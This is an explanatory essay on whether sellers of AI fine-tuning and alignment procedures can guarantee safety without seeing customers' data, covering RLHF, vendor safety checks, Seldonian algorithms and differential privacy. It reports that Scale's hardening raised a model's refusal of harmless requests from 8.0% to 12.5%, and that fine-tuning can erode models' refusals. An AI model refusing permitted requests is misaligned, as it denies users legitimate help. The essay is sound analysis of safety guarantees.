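# Can an alignment procedure be sold separately from the data it is applied to?

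## What the seller supplies and what the customer supplies

An alignment procedure is a training method meant to make an AI model behave as its owner intends and avoid doing harm. AI developers worked out the best-known procedures on their own models. Several companies now sell such procedures, or services that run them, to customers who bring their own data, such as a bank with call transcripts or a hospital with patient notes. Microsoft lists "Compliance and Safety" among the uses of its fine-tuning service, which means a customer can train a model to follow its own policies and the regulations that apply to it. The seller did not write the customer's data and may never look at it. What the seller can promise about the finished model depends on how much of the training it controls.

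### How the training works

A large language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights. Customers usually start with a base model, which already writes fluently and has usually had some safety training from its developer. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Microsoft does this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of numbers instead of the full set and is therefore faster and cheaper.

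The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning. The dataset consists of pairs, each with a prompt *x* and a good answer *y*, and training adjusts the weights θ to make the good answers more probable. Formally, it minimises

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(y | x),

where the sum runs over all the pairs and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to answer *y* after prompt *x*. Nothing in this formula refers to truth or harm. An example with a wrong dose in it pulls the weights towards the wrong dose, just as an example with the right dose pulls them towards the right one.

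Often people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect answer themselves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick one, and each pick is a preference label. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give every answer a score r(x, y), so that the answers people preferred score higher. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Finally the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the weights to maximise

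E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_M).

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty, scaled by β, on how far the new model's answers have moved from those of the base model M. Human judgement about harm enters only through the labels. If the raters tend to pick whichever answer sounds more confident, the reward model learns to give confident-sounding answers higher scores.

One variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Another, reinforcement fine-tuning, replaces the raters with a grader, which is a program or another model that scores each answer against a stated rule.

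From here on, M is the base model, D is the data the customer brings, A is the procedure, and A(M, D) is the resulting model. D covers the example pairs, the preference labels and any grader the customer writes. A covers the rest: the formula, the settings, the stopping rule, and any screening and testing the seller has built in. Training involves some randomness, such as in the order of the examples, so running A twice on the same M and D can give slightly different models. If A includes a test that the model fails, the customer may get no model.

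### Three products and one hospital

A hospital group that holds 20,000 consultation notes might want an assistant for its doctors. The group's most important requirement is that the assistant never give dangerous dosing advice. It could choose a fine-tuning API, an RLHF toolkit or an automated machine learning (AutoML) service. The product determines which choices the seller makes and which the customer makes.

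| Choice | Fine-tuning API | RLHF toolkit | AutoML service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Customer, from the seller's menu | Customer, from any model whose weights it can get | Service, after trying many candidates |
| Examples | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Preference labels | Customer, if the method needs them | Customer's raters | Usually none; the customer labels the outcome to predict |
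| Definition of harm | Seller for general categories, customer for everything else | Customer | Customer, through the choice of metric |
| Stopping rule | Seller's defaults, with some choice for the customer | Customer | Service, within the customer's budget |
| Final test | Seller's test, then the customer's | Customer | Service's score on the customer's held-out data |

A fine-tuning API is an online service. The customer uploads a file, the seller uses it to train a model on its own machines, and the customer then sends queries to the trained model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the steps. The hospital would first turn its notes into pairs, perhaps a description of a patient followed by the advice the doctor gave. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones, so the hospital's 20,000 notes are more than enough, and their content is a bigger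 concern than their number. Before training, the hospital sets some pairs aside for testing, picks a base model and a method, and starts the job. Training goes through the file several times. The service saves a usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass and keeps the last three, so the hospital can go back to an earlier one if later passes made the model memorise the notes instead of learning from them.

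The seller then runs its own test. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company checks the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, sexual content, violence, instructions for self-harm and help with illicit acts. OpenAI sets a threshold for each category in advance and blocks the model from deployment if too many answers fail. The category closest to the hospital's concern is "advice", which OpenAI defines as advice or guidance that violates its policies, but no category is about dosing. A model that doubled every dose of a blood thinner could well pass all 13. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations for their own use.

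Microsoft checks the data as well as the model. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, describes a scan of the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the scan finds too much harmful content, the job fails. After training, the service simulates conversations with the new model and checks its answers for the same four kinds of harm. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and they do not pay for a run that fails either check. Neither check looks for dosing errors, such as a note that records 50 mg where the doctor meant 5 mg. To check for those, the hospital's own pharmacists have to write down which doses are dangerous for which patients, and then write questions to test whether the model gets them right.

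An RLHF toolkit is software that the customer runs itself. One example is NeMo RL, an open library from the chip maker NVIDIA, which used it with a companion package, NeMo Gym, to train its own model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. With a toolkit, the hospital would download an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published), rent the computers, have its doctors compare pairs of answers, and decide for itself when to stop and what to test. The supplier never sees D or A(M, D), so it can vouch for little besides the code. Suppliers of open-weight models are in a similar position. NVIDIA's documentation for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, for example, calls for additional testing on data from the customer's own use before anyone deploys the model.

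AutoML services mostly handle narrower tasks, such as predicting a label from a table. The hospital might turn its notes into a spreadsheet with columns for age, weight, kidney function, drug, dose, and whether a pharmacist later corrected the dose. The service trains many kinds of model with many settings, scores each on rows it has held back, and returns the best one when the budget of time or money runs out. The seller therefore makes more of the technical choices than with a toolkit or a fine-tuning API, but the hospital still picks the metric that determines which model is best. If the pharmacist corrected one dose in a hundred and the hospital picked plain accuracy, a model that never flags anything would score 99%.

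Procedure and data are less separate than the notation suggests. The prompts that OpenAI uses to test for its 13 harms are data too, and they are part of A. The base model was also shaped by its developer's safety data. A seller that promises something about "the procedure" is therefore partly making a promise about its own data. It can inspect that data, but it has to take the customer's D on trust or check it by machine.

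### Who sells what in December 2026

OpenAI ran what was probably the best-known fine-tuning API. OpenAI opened it to all comers in August 2023, starting with GPT-3.5, and by April 2024 thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. It is now closing it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could not start one.
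- From 2 July 2026, the same went for organisations that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers lose the ability to start new jobs.

The hospital, as a new customer, is already too late.

The timetable does not include a reason, but OpenAI gave one based on demand and cost in an email to developers. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), a post on the blog of the software company Tessl, quotes the email. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it sees fewer cases that need fine-tuning.

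Models that customers have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model underneath. It has already done so for some, setting 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), from the technology site Digital Matters, says that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions will leave the API on 14 January 2027. If so, the models that customers built on them will go too. This matters for safety promises because A(M, D) lasts only as long as M does. When M is retired, the hospital has to run the procedure again on a different base model and retest the result. It would also need somewhere to run the tests, since OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation platform to shut down on 30 November 2026 and pointed customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

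Microsoft, by contrast, has expanded its fine-tuning service. Its platform, Microsoft Foundry, sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models as well as others. In February 2026 a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) told existing customers, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, that they could keep training those two models until at least the end of September and keep using the results until 31 March 2027. For the GPT-4.1 family, training was to continue until the base model retires, with another year of use after that. In May Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available, though only to customers it admits. It has also added open-weight models, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and a tool that generates training examples from documents the customer uploads. This tool makes it less clear what the seller supplies and what the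 customer supplies. If Microsoft's software gets a dose wrong when it turns the hospital's notes into example pairs, the error is in the customer's D but came from the seller's software.

Another recent product has the customer supply part of the procedure. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) announced a public preview of "Programmed Training" on 24 November. The customer writes the training loop, the code that decides what happens at each step, and Foundry runs it on Microsoft's processors. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, had launched Tinker, a service that divides the work the same way, in October 2025. A hospital that bought either would be supplying D and a good part of A, so a promise about "the procedure" would cover mainly the machinery. Microsoft's marketing piece *From model choice to your durable advantage* (November 2026) says that Foundry customers also define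 success themselves, before evaluating candidate models against their own data.

When Sawers wrote in May 2026, Google still offered managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models through its Vertex AI platform, and Amazon still offered it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock.

### Selling the data along with the procedure

A seller can also supply the data along with the procedure. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, gave a detailed example on 1 December 2026. Its *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* describes how the company trained NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models to be safer in four areas of risk to businesses. One is adversarial misuse, where a user seeks help with something dangerous, often by disguising the request.

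For that area, Scale began with supervised fine-tuning on its own "Safety Calibration" data, a set of dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts that its red team (staff who attack models to find their weaknesses) had built. It then generated more examples with open-weight models and continued with DPO. Scale measured the result on FORTRESS, its own benchmark of 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless look-alikes. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the risk score of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning fell from 25.8 to 15.3, where lower is better. With reasoning off, it fell from 56.4 to 38.1. But with reasoning on, the score for refusing harmless requests rose from 8.0% to 12.5%.

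Another of the four areas is profiling, where a model ranks or sorts people by traits it has guessed, such as religion. Scale wrote a new test with 260 such requests, each paired with a lawful version of the same task. It then trained a larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, by reinforcement learning with NeMo RL. The share of profiling requests that the model declined rose from 8% to 59%, and it still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions. The training took 27 hours of processor time and cost about $186. NeMo RL is free to download and the computing is nearly free, but the hospital could not easily get the prompts and the tests for itself.

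Scale could report these figures because it had chosen the model, the examples, the definition of harm and the test in advance. The figures measure particular models after training on known data. A seller that has never seen D has no such figures to report, although Scale's are open to the objection that it built both the training set and the benchmark. If the hospital fine-tuned the hardened Lightning on 20,000 notes, that could weaken the earlier safety training, and Scale's scores would describe only the model before fine-tuning. The scores would not cover dosing in any case, because none of the four areas is about medicine.

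## What it means to guarantee a procedure

A seller that guarantees a procedure before the dataset D arrives is making a promise about models that nobody has trained yet. The strength of the promise depends on which datasets it covers and on what the seller is allowed to do when training goes badly.

### Four promises

"Safe" needs a definition first, and Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, supply a convenient one. They use a function g that turns a trained model into a number, and they count the model as misbehaving when that number is above zero. For the hospital, g could be the share of dosing questions on which the assistant gives dangerous advice, minus 0.001. A model is then safe if it gives dangerous advice on at most one question in a thousand. Once g is fixed, a seller can promise four different things:

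- An unconditional guarantee: g(A(M, D)) ≤ 0 for every dataset D that a customer could submit.
- A conditional guarantee: g(A(M, D)) ≤ 0 for every D that meets stated assumptions, such as "two pharmacists have checked every dose".
- A probabilistic guarantee: Pr(g(A(M, D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where D is a random sample from some population and δ is the failure probability.
- A safe-or-nothing guarantee: for every D, the procedure either returns a model with g ≤ 0 or returns no model.

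The unconditional guarantee is the strongest and implies the other three. A conditional guarantee leaves some of the work to the customer, so if the pharmacists missed a wrong dose and the assistant repeats it, the seller has broken no promise.

The hospital's probabilistic guarantee is easy to misread because it contains two probabilities. The one in a thousand describes a model, while δ describes the procedure. Thomas and colleagues insist that a given model either meets the limit or does not, and that chance comes in only because the procedure might have received a different sample. Suppose δ is 0.05 and 100 hospitals each bring a random sample of notes. On average, up to five of them will get a model that breaks the limit. Those hospitals will have unsafe models, not "95% safe" ones, and probably won't know it.

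The guarantee also assumes that the notes are a random sample from the population the assistant will be used on. It does not hold if the hospital takes its notes from adult wards and uses the assistant in the children's ward, or if somebody picked the notes in order to cause trouble.

A safe-or-nothing guarantee protects against harm as well as an unconditional one does, but the customer may pay for training and receive no model. Taken literally, it also requires a test that never errs. Sellers can more realistically guarantee that the procedure will return an unsafe model with probability at most δ, while still allowing it to return nothing. Thomas and colleagues chose this form for their Seldonian algorithms because they think nobody can, in general, guarantee that a learned system will never misbehave.

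### The procedure that does nothing

The trivial procedure A₀(M, D) = M satisfies a kind of unconditional guarantee. It ignores the customer's file D and returns the base model M, so the result is exactly as safe as M whatever the file contains. A seller could truthfully put that in a contract, but the hospital would get back the model it started with, untrained on its notes.

A procedure that always returns no model satisfies the safe-or-nothing guarantee with δ = 0. Thomas and colleagues point this out about their own framework and say that designers should also score procedures on usefulness, where this one would come last. A seller's safety promise therefore means little until the customer also knows how much the procedure can learn and how often it returns no model.

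"As safe as M" may not be very safe either. M might already give poor dosing advice, and its own safety training has limits. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, describes 2024 work implying that training that weakens bad behaviour without removing it cannot guarantee safety against users who try to trick the model.

### Why no useful procedure is safe on all data

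The case against an unconditional guarantee has three premises:

1. A useful procedure must respond to its data.
2. Some data that a customer may submit then produce an unsafe model.
3. The seller cannot always recognise such data before training.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to rule out the guarantee for a procedure that trains on every file it receives. Premise 3 blocks an obvious repair, in which the seller runs A₀ on the bad files and trains normally on the rest.

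Premise 1 is hard to deny in the hospital's case. The hospital wants M fine-tuned because M lacks information about the hospital's protocols. If the notes show patients starting on 5 mg of a drug, the assistant should give 5 mg as the starting dose, and if next year's notes show 2.5 mg, retraining should change the answer to 2.5 mg.

Premise 2 almost follows, because the procedure can teach a model a wrong dose as readily as a right one. Fine-tuning may weaken a model's safety even without bad data. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, several with no harmful content, and every dataset made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this weakening as a structural property of fine-tuning.

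The problem behind premise 3 is that a file of notes does not contain the facts needed to check the notes. A dose of 50 mg is right for one drug and dangerous for another, and even for the same drug it can be right for one patient and wrong for another. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about criminal justice. Developers sometimes use arrest records to train models that predict reoffending, but these records cover only some crimes and reflect where the police chose to look. Nobody can discover this from the records alone, without knowing how they were produced.

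### Three ways to resist the argument

Premise 1 leaves room for degrees. A seller might let the data change the model only a little, so that no file can do much damage. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, worked out what such a limit achieves. They start from a safety-trained model with weights θₛ and allow fine-tuning to move the weights by a distance of at most r. They measure safety by a gap G, which is how much worse the model predicts the answers in its original safety data than an ideal model would. Then

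G(θ) ≤ G(θₛ) + L · r,

where L is the fastest rate at which G can change near θₛ. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the customer's data, so the bound holds for every D. To take invented numbers, if L were 2 and r were 0.1, G could rise by at most 0.2. The model's probability of giving the safe answers would then fall by no more than about 18%, on a geometric average.

This guarantee is unconditional, and it is the best reply to the argument as stated. But a seller would have to know L, which Chen and colleagues only assume to exist, and finding a usefully small value for a model with billions of weights is hard. The bound also covers only behaviour that the original safety data represent, which may not include dosing. Tightening the limit also restricts what the model can learn, and at r = 0 the procedure is A₀ again. In the experiments with Llama-2-7B, a tight limit kept the safety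 gap small but held back new skills more than a rival method that mixes safety examples into the training. The safety data in these experiments were Orca, a general set of instructions and answers, so the results measure how well a model keeps its earlier training, not whether it still refuses dangerous requests. The KL penalty in RLHF is a looser version of the same idea, since it discourages distance from the base model without capping it.

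A cleverer seller might let the weights move freely except in the directions that matter for safety, which seem to be few. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety training, while removing a random 3% made almost no difference. Since there are billions of directions, training on an unrelated task should rarely move the weights in those few.

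Springer and colleagues argue that this protection fades as training continues. Even if the first steps run at right angles to the sensitive directions, later steps can curve towards them. Under their assumptions, the drift into those directions grows with t², where t is training time. The damage grows with the square of the drift, or t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about sixteen. The proof covers early training and needs three conditions: safety depends on a few sharp directions, training starts out nearly at right angles to them, and the curvature then pushes towards them. The researchers confirmed the first condition by experiment, but found that calculating the curvature would take too much computation. They call the damage "inevitable", which is too strong until somebody shows how often the curvature condition holds. Their result also doesn't rule out protection if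 the seller keeps recalculating the sensitive directions during training. It is consistent with the bound from Chen and colleagues, which limits movement in every direction at once.

Another way to resist the argument is to grant that some files produce unsafe models, but not hand those models over. The seller trains, tests the result, and returns M if the result fails. A perfect test would defeat the argument, because the customer would always get either a safe model or M, and good data could still change the model as much as the customer liked.

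Real tests fall short in two ways. A model that gives dangerous advice on one question in 500 exceeds the hospital's limit, yet it has about a 37% chance of answering 500 random questions correctly. More questions reduce that chance but never to zero, so the guarantee still needs δ. The source of the questions matters even more. If the seller sets aside some of the hospital's own notes for testing, and the notes contain doubled doses, the test will contain them too and the bad model will get full marks. If the seller writes the questions itself, errors in the hospital's notes cannot corrupt them, but the seller does not know the hospital's doses.

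As for premise 3, a seller only needs to recognise some good files and reject the rest, not identify every bad one. For example, it could accept only notes that list the drug, dose, age and weight in fixed fields, and check each dose against a published table. A machine could then verify the condition of the guarantee, which makes it worth much more than a guarantee that relies on the customer's word. This suits narrow tasks for which somebody already has the right answers, though a hospital with a complete table of them may not need to train a model. For free text, the seller would still have to guess which files are good. Checking doses is not enough either, because a file with no errors can still weaken the model's refusals on other topics. A guarantee that covers those refusals could therefore be false even if every dose passes the check.

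A seller can combine all three methods, and probably should. The seller would still be offering limited learning, a failure probability or a restricted class of data, and the customer should know which.

### A guarantee that does hold for every dataset

Computer scientists already have a guarantee that holds for all data, and companies sell it, though the argument might seem to rule out such guarantees. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that nobody can re-identify a person in a database if the customer uses the vendor's software. Such products are based on differential privacy, which Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, present as a promise to each person in a database that contributing their data will not affect them, whatever else anyone knows or publishes.

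In its pure form, the definition covers every pair of datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ by one person's record, and every set S of possible results. A procedure A is ε-differentially private if

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S].

When ε is 0, the two datasets give exactly the same distribution of results. A small ε means that one person's record can change that distribution only slightly.

An old survey method called randomised response satisfies this definition. Suppose the hospital asks 1,000 nurses whether they have given a wrong dose in the past year. Each nurse flips a coin in private. On tails, she answers truthfully. On heads, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. A nurse who has made an error says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A nurse who has not says "yes" only after two heads, with probability 1/4. Either way, the recorded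 answer is the true one with probability 3/4. The ratio between the two chances of a "yes" is 3, and so is the ratio for a "no". As Ligett (2016), in *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response*, sets out, the method is therefore differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. (The neighbouring datasets here differ in one nurse's true answer.)

A manager who sees a nurse's "yes" cannot conclude that she made an error, because the answer at most triples the odds that she did. The hospital can still estimate the share of nurses who made an error. If that share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so if 350 of the 1,000 nurses say "yes", the estimate of p is 20%. This estimate is less precise than if everyone had answered truthfully, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points instead of 1.3.

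The proof doesn't depend on who the nurses are or how many made mistakes. It holds for every dataset because its only randomness comes from the coins, which are part of the procedure. More advanced methods also have this property. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues add random noise to the true answer to a query, in proportion to how much one record could change that answer. One record can change a count of patients, for instance, by at most one.

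The guarantee can hold for all data because it depends only on how the results from two nearly identical datasets compare, not on whether either result is good. Dwork and Roth illustrate this with a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result. But the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's record, so by this definition it has not violated the smoker's privacy. Similarly, the hospital could use a differentially private procedure to train on notes in which every dose is doubled. The assistant would recommend double doses, and the privacy guarantee would still hold.

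Some safety carries over between similar datasets. If an ε-differentially private procedure returns an unsafe model with probability q on correct notes, that probability is at most e^ε · q after one record is altered, which is why researchers have tried differential privacy against data poisoning. But for k altered records the factor is e^(kε). With ε = ln 3 and ten altered records, it is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, so the bound is useless unless q is tiny, and a good dataset may differ from a thoroughly bad one in thousands of records.

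A privacy guarantee also holds under later use. Ligett gives the theorem that further processing of a private result, without going back to the data, cannot make it less private. No such theorem holds for safety, since a hospital can fine-tune a safe model into an unsafe one within hours.

Even with privacy, the customer has to choose how much the probabilities can differ. The definition only limits that difference, so the vendor in NIST's example claims more than the definition guarantees when it says re-identification is "impossible". "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness," says Gary Howarth, who helped write NIST's guidelines. He adds that users have to answer the question every time they apply the method to data.

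### Who defines harm

People who use differential privacy can share one definition even if they disagree about ε, but it is much less clear that everyone can share the same g.

A toxicology laboratory and a school could both buy fine-tuning on the same file of 5,000 questions and answers about poisons, covering how much of each is fatal, how fast it acts and which blood tests miss it. The laboratory wants a model for staff who advise emergency doctors, and the school wants a chemistry helper for 13-year-olds. M, D and A are the same, so apart from randomness in training, both customers would get the same model, which would be safe for one and dangerous for the other. When a user asks how much paracetamol is fatal, the laboratory needs an accurate answer at once, because a refusal could lead to a death. The school needs the model to refuse or, better, to point the child to help.

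This strengthens premise 3, because no screen that examines only the file can be right for both customers. The school could tell the model that its users are children, but safety would then depend on the school's instructions as well as its data, and the seller has seen neither.

So the seller also needs the customer's definition of harm, and the procedure becomes A(M, D, g). In Thomas and colleagues' framework, the user defines bad behaviour and the designer has to build a procedure that respects any definition within a broad class, so the seller can do the statistics without knowing toxicology. But they also say that their framework does not deal with behaviour the user never considered, so a school that forgot about poisons would get a guarantee that left them out.

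Customers may find g hard to write even when they know what they are worried about. Weerts and colleagues studied this problem in AutoML services that try to make models both fair and accurate. These services usually have the customer pick a fairness metric, then search for an accurate model that scores well on it. Two popular metrics are demographic parity, under which the model selects the same share of each group, and equalised odds, under which it makes errors at the same rates in each group.

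Equalised odds and demographic parity can conflict. Suppose a hospital wants a model that flags patients for a follow-up visit, and 30 out of 100 patients in one group need the visit but only 10 out of 100 in another. A perfect model flags exactly those patients. It satisfies equalised odds because it makes no errors. But it breaks demographic parity because it flags 30% of one group and 10% of the other. To flag 20 in each group, it would have to miss at least 10 patients who need the visit and call in at least 10 who don't. Whether that is worth doing depends on why the groups differ. If doctors have been underdiagnosing the second group for years, the figure of 10 may be too low, in which case a model that reproduces it would miss patients who need the visit.

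A model can also satisfy a metric while defeating the metric's purpose. Weerts and colleagues borrow the example of an employer who achieves demographic parity by inviting the least qualified women to interview, none of whom gets the job. The law also does not settle in advance whether satisfying a metric is enough. Developers often use the "four-fifths rule" as a threshold, but it comes from a narrow area of US employment law, and EU anti-discrimination law depends on context and interpretation.

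They conclude that "fairness cannot be automated", and they recommend calling these products "fairness-aware AutoML" rather than "fair AutoML" so that nobody thinks the tool guarantees a fair result. Their paper is about models that predict labels from data, and they think generative AI needs further work, but it is hard to see why harm would be easier to define for a chatbot that can talk about anything. They still see value in the products. They argue that a fair model built for one setting rarely suits another, but that the process of searching for a good trade-off between goals the user has set does carry over. A seller can honestly offer that process if the seller also states what it assumes and where not to use it.

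A seller could reply that the toxicology example is unusual, and that some harms are the same for everyone. Neither the laboratory nor the school wants a model that produces sexual material about children or helps somebody plan a massacre. On this view, the seller should make a fixed list of such harms and limit its guarantee to them. OpenAI's 13 categories and Microsoft's four are attempts at something similar.

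This reply seems right, but the core has to be small. One of OpenAI's categories is instructions for self-harm, which might include a bare statement of the fatal dose of paracetamol, but the toxicology laboratory needs that information. Each category has to be narrow enough that no legitimate customer needs what it forbids, but narrowing a category leaves more harm outside the guarantee. The three-premise argument also still applies when g is fixed in this way, because a customer's data can still produce a model that violates the core. The advantage is that the seller can write the test questions before any customer arrives and keep them secret, so a customer's bad file can't corrupt them.

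## Procedures that test the model and may refuse to return it

A seller that tests every model before handing it over can make a promise that holds whatever the training examples contain. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, Science, 2019) presents the best-known version of this idea, the Seldonian framework, named after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's Foundation novels.

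These procedures were meant to move the burden of preventing harm from the person who uses a learning algorithm to the person who designs it. A doctor who trains a model usually knows what would count as harm, but not which settings of the algorithm would lead to it. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work, says that when a system misbehaves, researchers should ask how they could have designed the algorithm so that its user could avoid the problem, rather than what the user did wrong.

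### How the safety test works

A Seldonian algorithm *a* has to satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

which is the probabilistic guarantee described earlier, with g as the customer's measure of harm. The usual design has four steps:

1. Split the data D at random into two parts, D₁ and D₂. One of the algorithms that Thomas and colleagues built puts 20% of the records in D₁ and 80% in D₂.
2. Use D₁ to train a single candidate model that does its job well and looks likely to pass the test. This step is called candidate selection.
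3. Run the candidate on D₂ and calculate an upper bound U. The formula for U has to guarantee that U is at least as large as the candidate's true g with probability 1 − δ or more.
4. Return the candidate if U ≤ 0. Otherwise return the answer "No Solution Found".

An unsafe model reaches the customer only if its true g is above zero while U is at or below zero. In that case U is smaller than g, which it was supposed to exceed, and that happens with probability at most δ.

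The argument does not depend on how step 2 chose the candidate, so the seller needs assumptions only about the test cases in D₂. Even if half the doses in the training notes were wrong, the guarantee would hold as long as the test cases were sound. The hospital's pharmacists could never check 20,000 notes properly, but they might manage 1,000 test questions. The hospital has to prepare these questions separately instead of taking D₂ from the same flawed file.

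D₂ also must not be used in step 2, because a model trained on the test cases could do well on them and badly on everything else.

"No Solution Found" can mean that the candidate was unsafe, that there were too few test cases to tell, or that the customer asked for something impossible, such as two fairness measures that conflict. The hospital would then keep using the base model, or use no model. Thomas and colleagues point out that this works only where doing nothing new is acceptable, so the framework may not suit applications that must produce some other decision.

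### Grades and insulin

In their main experiment, Thomas and colleagues used the entrance exam scores of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict their average grades over their first three semesters at university. Three standard methods predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women, and the two average errors differed by 0.27 or 0.28 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then defined harm as a difference of more than 0.05 points, set δ to 0.05 and ran versions of their own algorithm. The difference fell to 0.03 points or less, and the predictions became slightly less accurate overall.

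The algorithm returned a model in all 43,303 runs. But each run left out only one student, so the runs used almost identical data and should not count as thousands of separate successes. A conventional method, which subtracts a penalty for unequal errors, also reduced the difference to 0.04 when the penalty was large. With a smaller penalty, the difference stayed at 0.26, and a user would not know beforehand how large the penalty had to be.

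A related task, predicting whether a student's average would be above 3.0, tested the guarantee better. The researchers tried five definitions of fairness and many dataset sizes, with 250 trials for each size. Their Seldonian algorithms violated the chosen definition in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition and dataset size. Two specialised fairness algorithms each failed under at least one definition, often when data were scarce. The drawback was that the Seldonian algorithms returned no model in many of the trials with little data.

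Thomas and colleagues also simulated the treatment of type 1 diabetes. Patients use a formula to calculate how much insulin to inject before a meal, and too much can cause low blood sugar, which in severe cases leads to coma or death. The algorithm could change a simulated patient's formula only when it had strong statistical evidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. In 200 trials it never made low blood sugar more common, and it could improve on the original formula with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm that was only penalized for low blood sugar often proposed formulas that made it more common. The researchers did not intend either algorithm for clinical use.

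The user of the insulin algorithm does not have to know which formulas are dangerous. In UMass Amherst's example, a medical researcher marks the past blood sugar readings that fell too low. In the grades example, the user can type in a rule, such as a limit of 0.1 on the difference in false negative rates between men and women.

### How many test cases a promise needs

Suppose the hospital has a set of especially hard dosing questions and will accept dangerous advice on at most 5% of them, with δ = 0.05. The seller scores each answer 1 if it is dangerous and 0 if it is not. One way to calculate the bound is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, which gives

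U = p̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) − 0.05,

where m is the number of test questions and p̂ is the share of dangerous answers among them. The square root is a margin for bad luck in the choice of questions.

| Test questions | Margin (percentage points) | Highest observed rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.7 | None |
| 600 | 5.0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 3.8% |

With 1,000 questions, the model passes if at most 11 answers are dangerous. With 200 questions, even a model that gives no dangerous answers fails, because the margin alone is larger than the limit.

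Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it covers every distribution of scores between 0 and 1. When every score is either 0 or 1, the seller can instead calculate the exact probability that a model at the limit would do at least as well as the candidate. This test would pass a model with up to 4 dangerous answers in 200, or up to 38 in 1,000.

The choice of method matters even more for rare harms. A model that gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers has a 5% chance of answering about 30,000 questions without giving any. The exact test therefore needs about 30,000 answers with no failure to support a limit of one in 10,000, while Hoeffding's inequality would require about 150 million. For the hospital's original limit of one in 1,000, the exact test needs about 3,000 answers with no failure, and somebody has to judge each of them.

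A model that meets the safety limit can easily fail such a test. If the limit is one dangerous answer in 10,000 and a model gives one in 20,000, it has only a 22% chance of giving 30,000 safe answers in a row. The seller could ask more questions and allow a few dangerous answers, but the test would cost more.

Student's t-test, which estimates the margin from how much the scores vary, is often used to reduce the amount of data needed. In a simulated hiring example, Thomas and colleagues needed about 300,000 records before their Hoeffding version returned a model more than half the time, but only about 10,000 with the t-test. The t-test assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution, which is usually only roughly true, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on it "quasi-Seldonian".

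The approximation can fail badly when harm is rare. If a model gives 50 clean answers, every score is 0, so the scores do not vary and the t-test's margin is zero. The model would then pass even a limit of one in a million. Yet a model that gives dangerous advice on 5% of questions has an 8% chance of giving 50 clean answers.

Thomas and colleagues warn designers against calling a quasi-Seldonian algorithm Seldonian by declaring that it is only for normally distributed data, when real data are only approximately normal. A seller could be tempted to put the same restriction in a contract, but the guarantee, though true, would then cover hardly any customers.

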